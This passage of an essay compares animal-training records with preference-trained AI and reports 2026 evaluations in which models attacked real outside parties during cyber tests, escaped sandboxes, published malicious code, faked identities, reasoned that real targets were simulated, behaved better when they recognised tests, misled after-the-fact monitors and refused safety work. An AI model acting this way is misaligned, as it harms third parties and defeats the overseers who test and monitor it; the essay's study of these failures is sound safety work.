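Gore, Hutchins and Ray (2006), in *A review of injuries caused by elephants in captivity*, combined newspaper articles, zoo reports and a European elephant group's data, and warned that the quality was uneven. A proper comparison of domesticated and wild species would need records of contact hours, harmless failures and training methods for both, but no published dataset seems to include all of these.

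The AZA's rule offers a chance to test at least the effect of barriers. Zoos could publish keepers' hours and injuries for the years before and after keepers stopped sharing space with elephants, and researchers could compare these figures with those from facilities that kept the old method.

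## What the animal record can say about preference-trained AI

The record of working animals is evidence about AI only if animal training and preference training are alike in the ways that matter. Many people have compared the two, but they disagree about which animal to use for the comparison.

### Dogs, wolves and tiger cubs

OpenAI has called the shaping of its models "more similar to training a dog than to ordinary programming", in a passage quoted by a joking blog post, *I think I've solved the AI alignment problem* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the analogy isn't perfect and used it only to explain that a neural network learns its behavior from data, whereas programmers write down what ordinary software should do.

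An essay in Scientific American suggested thinking of AI as an animal instead of as something superhuman or alien, because people have experience training animals. The designers of a learning system give it positive feedback when it does what they want, much as someone teaching a dog to sit gives it a treat when it sits.

*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a rat trainer, looks for practical lessons, such as training early, because operant conditioning works best in very young mammals. The first version assumed that AI models keep learning from their users' feedback. The author rewrote much of it after readers pointed out that developers generally fix a model's weights (its parameters) at release. This is a large difference from rats, which never stop learning.

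Other writers prefer the analogy of domestication, which changes a whole population rather than one animal. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, wondered whether OpenAI's engineers had found raw AI unfit for human company, so that the later stage of training does for a model what domestication did for wolves. daveshap, a commentator on Substack, stresses that nobody set out to create dogs. People fed and kept the wolves that were useful and pleasant and didn't bite, and a friendly population eventually split off from the wary one. In a philosophical version of the analogy, animals have no moral understanding, yet people have fitted some of them safely into human society, so perhaps developers don't need to make a machine moral before people can live with it.

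Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compared AI to a much less comforting animal. TechSpot quotes him as saying in 2025 that "we are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub", and that the owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He offered this as a way to understand the situation emotionally, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. But it implies that good behavior in a weak animal is poor evidence of how the same animal will behave once it is strong, and animal records can test that claim. The elephant and killer whale records partly support it, though strength seems to have made those animals' failures deadlier, not more frequent.

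A tiger cub is also a wild animal raised by hand. By August 2025 Hinton was proposing to give AI something like maternal instincts (Fortune, 2025). That is closer to breeding, because it would build in the inclination to protect people instead of training an animal that lacks it.

Is a trained model more like a hand-raised wild animal or a bred one? Developers choose what a model learns from and adjust all of its parameters without waiting for a useful mutation, which makes training look like a fast and precise form of breeding. But nobody selects most pre-training text for the character of the people who wrote it, and guide dog schools have changed behavior only slowly even when breeding for it.

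### The view that the comparison shows nothing

Some critics think it is a mistake to argue about AI by analogy to animals. They note that people who worry about AI compare it to a chimpanzee or a tiger, though a golden retriever would fit the known facts about training about as well. They also say that an analogy gives the impression that somebody has a working model of future AI when nobody does. They would rather argue directly from how AI systems work.

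One reply is that direct arguments also rest on intuition. Someone who extrapolates from current trends assumes that the future will resemble the recent past, which is also a comparison, though a less visible one. Defenders of the tiger comparison can add that people have domesticated very few species, and slowly.

The critics seem right to object to picking a single animal, but their objection is weaker against a comparison of conditions. The records of working animals suggest that reliability depended on several things, such as a task that suited the animal and someone who checked the results. If an AI system lacks one of these, we have one less reason to trust it, whichever animal we compare it to. Whether the system will actually fail has to be settled by evidence about AI itself.

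### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Some of the best evidence on how AI models behave without supervision comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was evaluating Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in a test that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off.

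Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and pressed the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

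The testers had set up the exercise wrongly, so it had no apparent solution. They also hadn't told the model not to trick people. Cyber Daily quotes the institute's explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training (training to act as people intend). So the institute had expected the training to hold in a situation that nobody had described to the model.

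In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

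After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where their answers acknowledged the harm. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

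In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

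Two other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified a company as real but attacked it because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the cases.

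### Does the task suit the learner?

Trained animals do best at tasks close to what they already tend to do. A chatbot's answer is much like the text it learned from in pre-training, but a day of working alone on a computer network is not. From the Brelands' principle, we would therefore expect better conduct in conversation than in long tasks, as Järviniemi and colleagues found. Their own explanation is that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The two explanations are hard to separate without knowing what the training contained.

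The tendency that competed with good conduct seems to come from training, though, not from an old instinct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the job. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and every one supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers do. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability probably isn't the explanation.

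The researchers had no access to the training, so their evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, found milder versions of this biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause. It also notes that many training exercises really are simulations, which may make a model more likely to conclude that it is in one when the evidence is unclear.

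The models' problem is more like that of the detection dogs that learned to alert to marker pens than that of the raccoon that wouldn't let go of its coin. The dogs learned their mistake from their trainers, while the raccoon had its urge before the Brelands trained it. If training caused the models' problem, better training should reduce it.

Anthropic tested this by taking a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and continuing its training with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits. In some of these, the task is impossible and the model earns its reward only by giving up. An automated grader scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises averaged 2.8.

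### Capability that keeps rising

A guide dog school can assume that its dogs in ten years will be about as strong and clever as today's. AI developers expect each model to be more capable than the last, so one model's safety record may not carry over to the next.

Three sets of simulated tests show how conduct has changed between model versions. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to send harmful code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic used a similar setting but counted any severely harmful act, including faking an identity or deceiving a person. It also measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox, the closed environment they work in, during ordinary software tasks.

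| Model | Tried to send harmful code to an outsider | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – | – |

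The conduct of OpenAI's models got worse with each version. The conduct of Anthropic's models got worse up to Mythos 5 and then improved a lot, so conduct doesn't have to get worse as models become more capable.

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. When it didn't carry out an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as did that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The other five models mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 may therefore resemble a small dog on a leash, whose clean record depends on being unable to do harm. A more capable model with the same inclinations would get past more of the obstacles.

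Opus 5 also scored differently on the two tests, with 1% in the British test and 31% in Anthropic's. The tests counted different things, which must explain some of the gap, and Anthropic's automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behavior. Neither figure estimates how often a model would do harm in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, though the sandbox results show that models also overstep in other kinds of work.

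Some of the numbers are uncertain for other reasons. Opus 4.8 ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, so it might have behaved differently in a real network.

### Choosing among models and copying the winner

More than half of the puppies at guide dog schools never qualify, and the schools later withdraw some of the dogs that do. AI developers can also select among models, but they have far fewer candidates.

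Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included early forms of the exercises in which giving up is the right answer. Training for the second left them out and penalized the model for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

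Guiding Eyes made a similar error when it bred from dogs that had passed their training and got more dogs that were too sensitive to touch. Both organizations chose by a sensible standard and got a trait they weren't measuring well.

The bigger difference between guide dogs and models comes after selection. When a guide dog starts to chase cats, the school withdraws that dog and the others carry on, but a fault in a model is in every copy. In Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7, four separate runs of the same exercise all attacked the same real company.

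A backup is less useful when it shares the original's faults. APOPO sends a second rat over the same ground in case the first one misses a mine. If each rat misses 10% of the mines and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss only 1%. Two copies of a model with the same blind spot could together miss nearly 10%. Copies don't always act alike, because a model's output is partly random. Mythos 5, for example, stayed within bounds in 34 of the institute's 43 runs. A second copy therefore helps with random mistakes but not much with systematic ones.

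Copies of a model together also do far more work than a dog. A guide dog that made one dangerous mistake in 10,000 crossings would make about three in its career. A model with the same error rate would make 100 a day if it handled a million tasks daily. But a correction reaches every copy at once, whereas a school has to retrain its dogs one by one.

### Behavior after the rewards stop

Detection dogs stop searching places where they never find anything. Nobody rewards a model after release, but unlike a dog, a model with fixed weights can't learn from the lack of reward. Its millionth answer comes from the same weights as its first. It should be immune both to extinction and to the kind of drift that ruined the Brelands' pigs, whose performance got worse with practice. This is the best argument for expecting trained behavior to hold better in AI than in animals.

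The argument covers the weights but not what happens during a single long task. As a model works, it reads a growing record of its own earlier steps, which can change what it does next. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. This looks a little like drift, but it doesn't carry over to a new run.

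Developers also keep training their models. Ji and colleagues had already found, in much smaller models, that a little unsafe training can undo a lot of safe training. Anthropic has similar evidence from a far more capable model. It retrained a variant of Opus 4.8 in exercises that encouraged reward hacking, or earning the reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In a simulation of an earlier real attack, this variant carried out the whole attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

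Further training can also improve conduct. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, and Mythos 5.1's stayed below 2 throughout. So the amount of later training seems to matter less than what it rewards. But these experiments changed the whole mix of training, so they don't show how well preference training alone would survive.

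Reward hacking resembles the case of a guide dog whose handler accidentally teaches it to stop checking for cars. Like the dog, the model is still learning from its rewards, but they reinforce the wrong behavior.

### Checking by people and by other models

Developers can check their models on a much larger scale than animal trainers can check their animals. After its first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Guide dog schools, by comparison, make about one follow-up visit per dog per year.

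Researchers can also restart a model from the same point many times and change one detail each time. They learned this way that Opus 4.7 responded to hints about authorization, while Mythos 5 mostly ignored signs that its target was real. Nobody could do this with the orca Tilikum, which is one reason experts still disagree about why he killed Dawn Brancheau.

Running many tests doesn't help with a situation that nobody thought to test. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. The explosives dogs that had never encountered a taped box failed in much the same way. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had also missed one of the four incidents.

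Other AI models now do much of the checking, with mixed results. The filters that Anthropic ships with its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. But one monitor that reviews work afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing real was at stake. It did much better when it was shown only the model's actions. A dog can't give its handler a plausible explanation for a mistake, though the handler's own expectations can affect where they call an alert.

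The most dependable protection would have been a barrier, like the one zoos put between a keeper and an elephant. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. That separation would have limited the harm whatever the model did.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do safety-related work. But UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in every test of cyber capability the institute ran.

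### Dogs in two rooms and models in a test

AI models may behave well mainly when they recognize a test, just as the Texas dogs searched well mainly in the room where searching was rewarded.

There are signs that AI models behave better when they recognize a test. While attempting the British scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, but it identified that purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models mentioned the possibility much more often, and they also misbehaved least. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

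Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and all informative, its true rate would very probably be below 1%. But if, for illustration, it recognized the test in 80% of them and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 60 runs would be informative, and a true rate of up to about 5% would be compatible with seeing no attacks. The real number of unrecognized runs is hard to establish because a model doesn't always put everything into its written reasoning.

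Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of one model's real internal work. Models that suspect their conduct is being tested tend to behave better, but in Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when its reasoning described the setting, or the people in it, as fake.

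Unlike the dogs, which learned from experience that searching one room rarely led to a reward, a released model doesn't learn from rewards while in use. It picks up clues about its setting from the task itself, and can do so in a test it has never seen. UK AISI once put an AI agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

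This also makes the dog trainers' remedy harder to copy. Planting harmless targets at an airport works because the dog can't know in advance which searches will lead to a reward. Testers of AI would need exercises that a model can't tell from real work, and these get harder to build as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main reconstruction of the incident because its reasoning so often referred to the simulation. Anthropic suspects that models can recognize its tests from messages written by an AI posing as a person.

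A dog that stops searching an empty room doesn't care how it looks to an examiner, but an AI model might. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Testers therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it expects an audience. The finding doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was managing its image, since Anthropic describes its answers as inconsistent in general.
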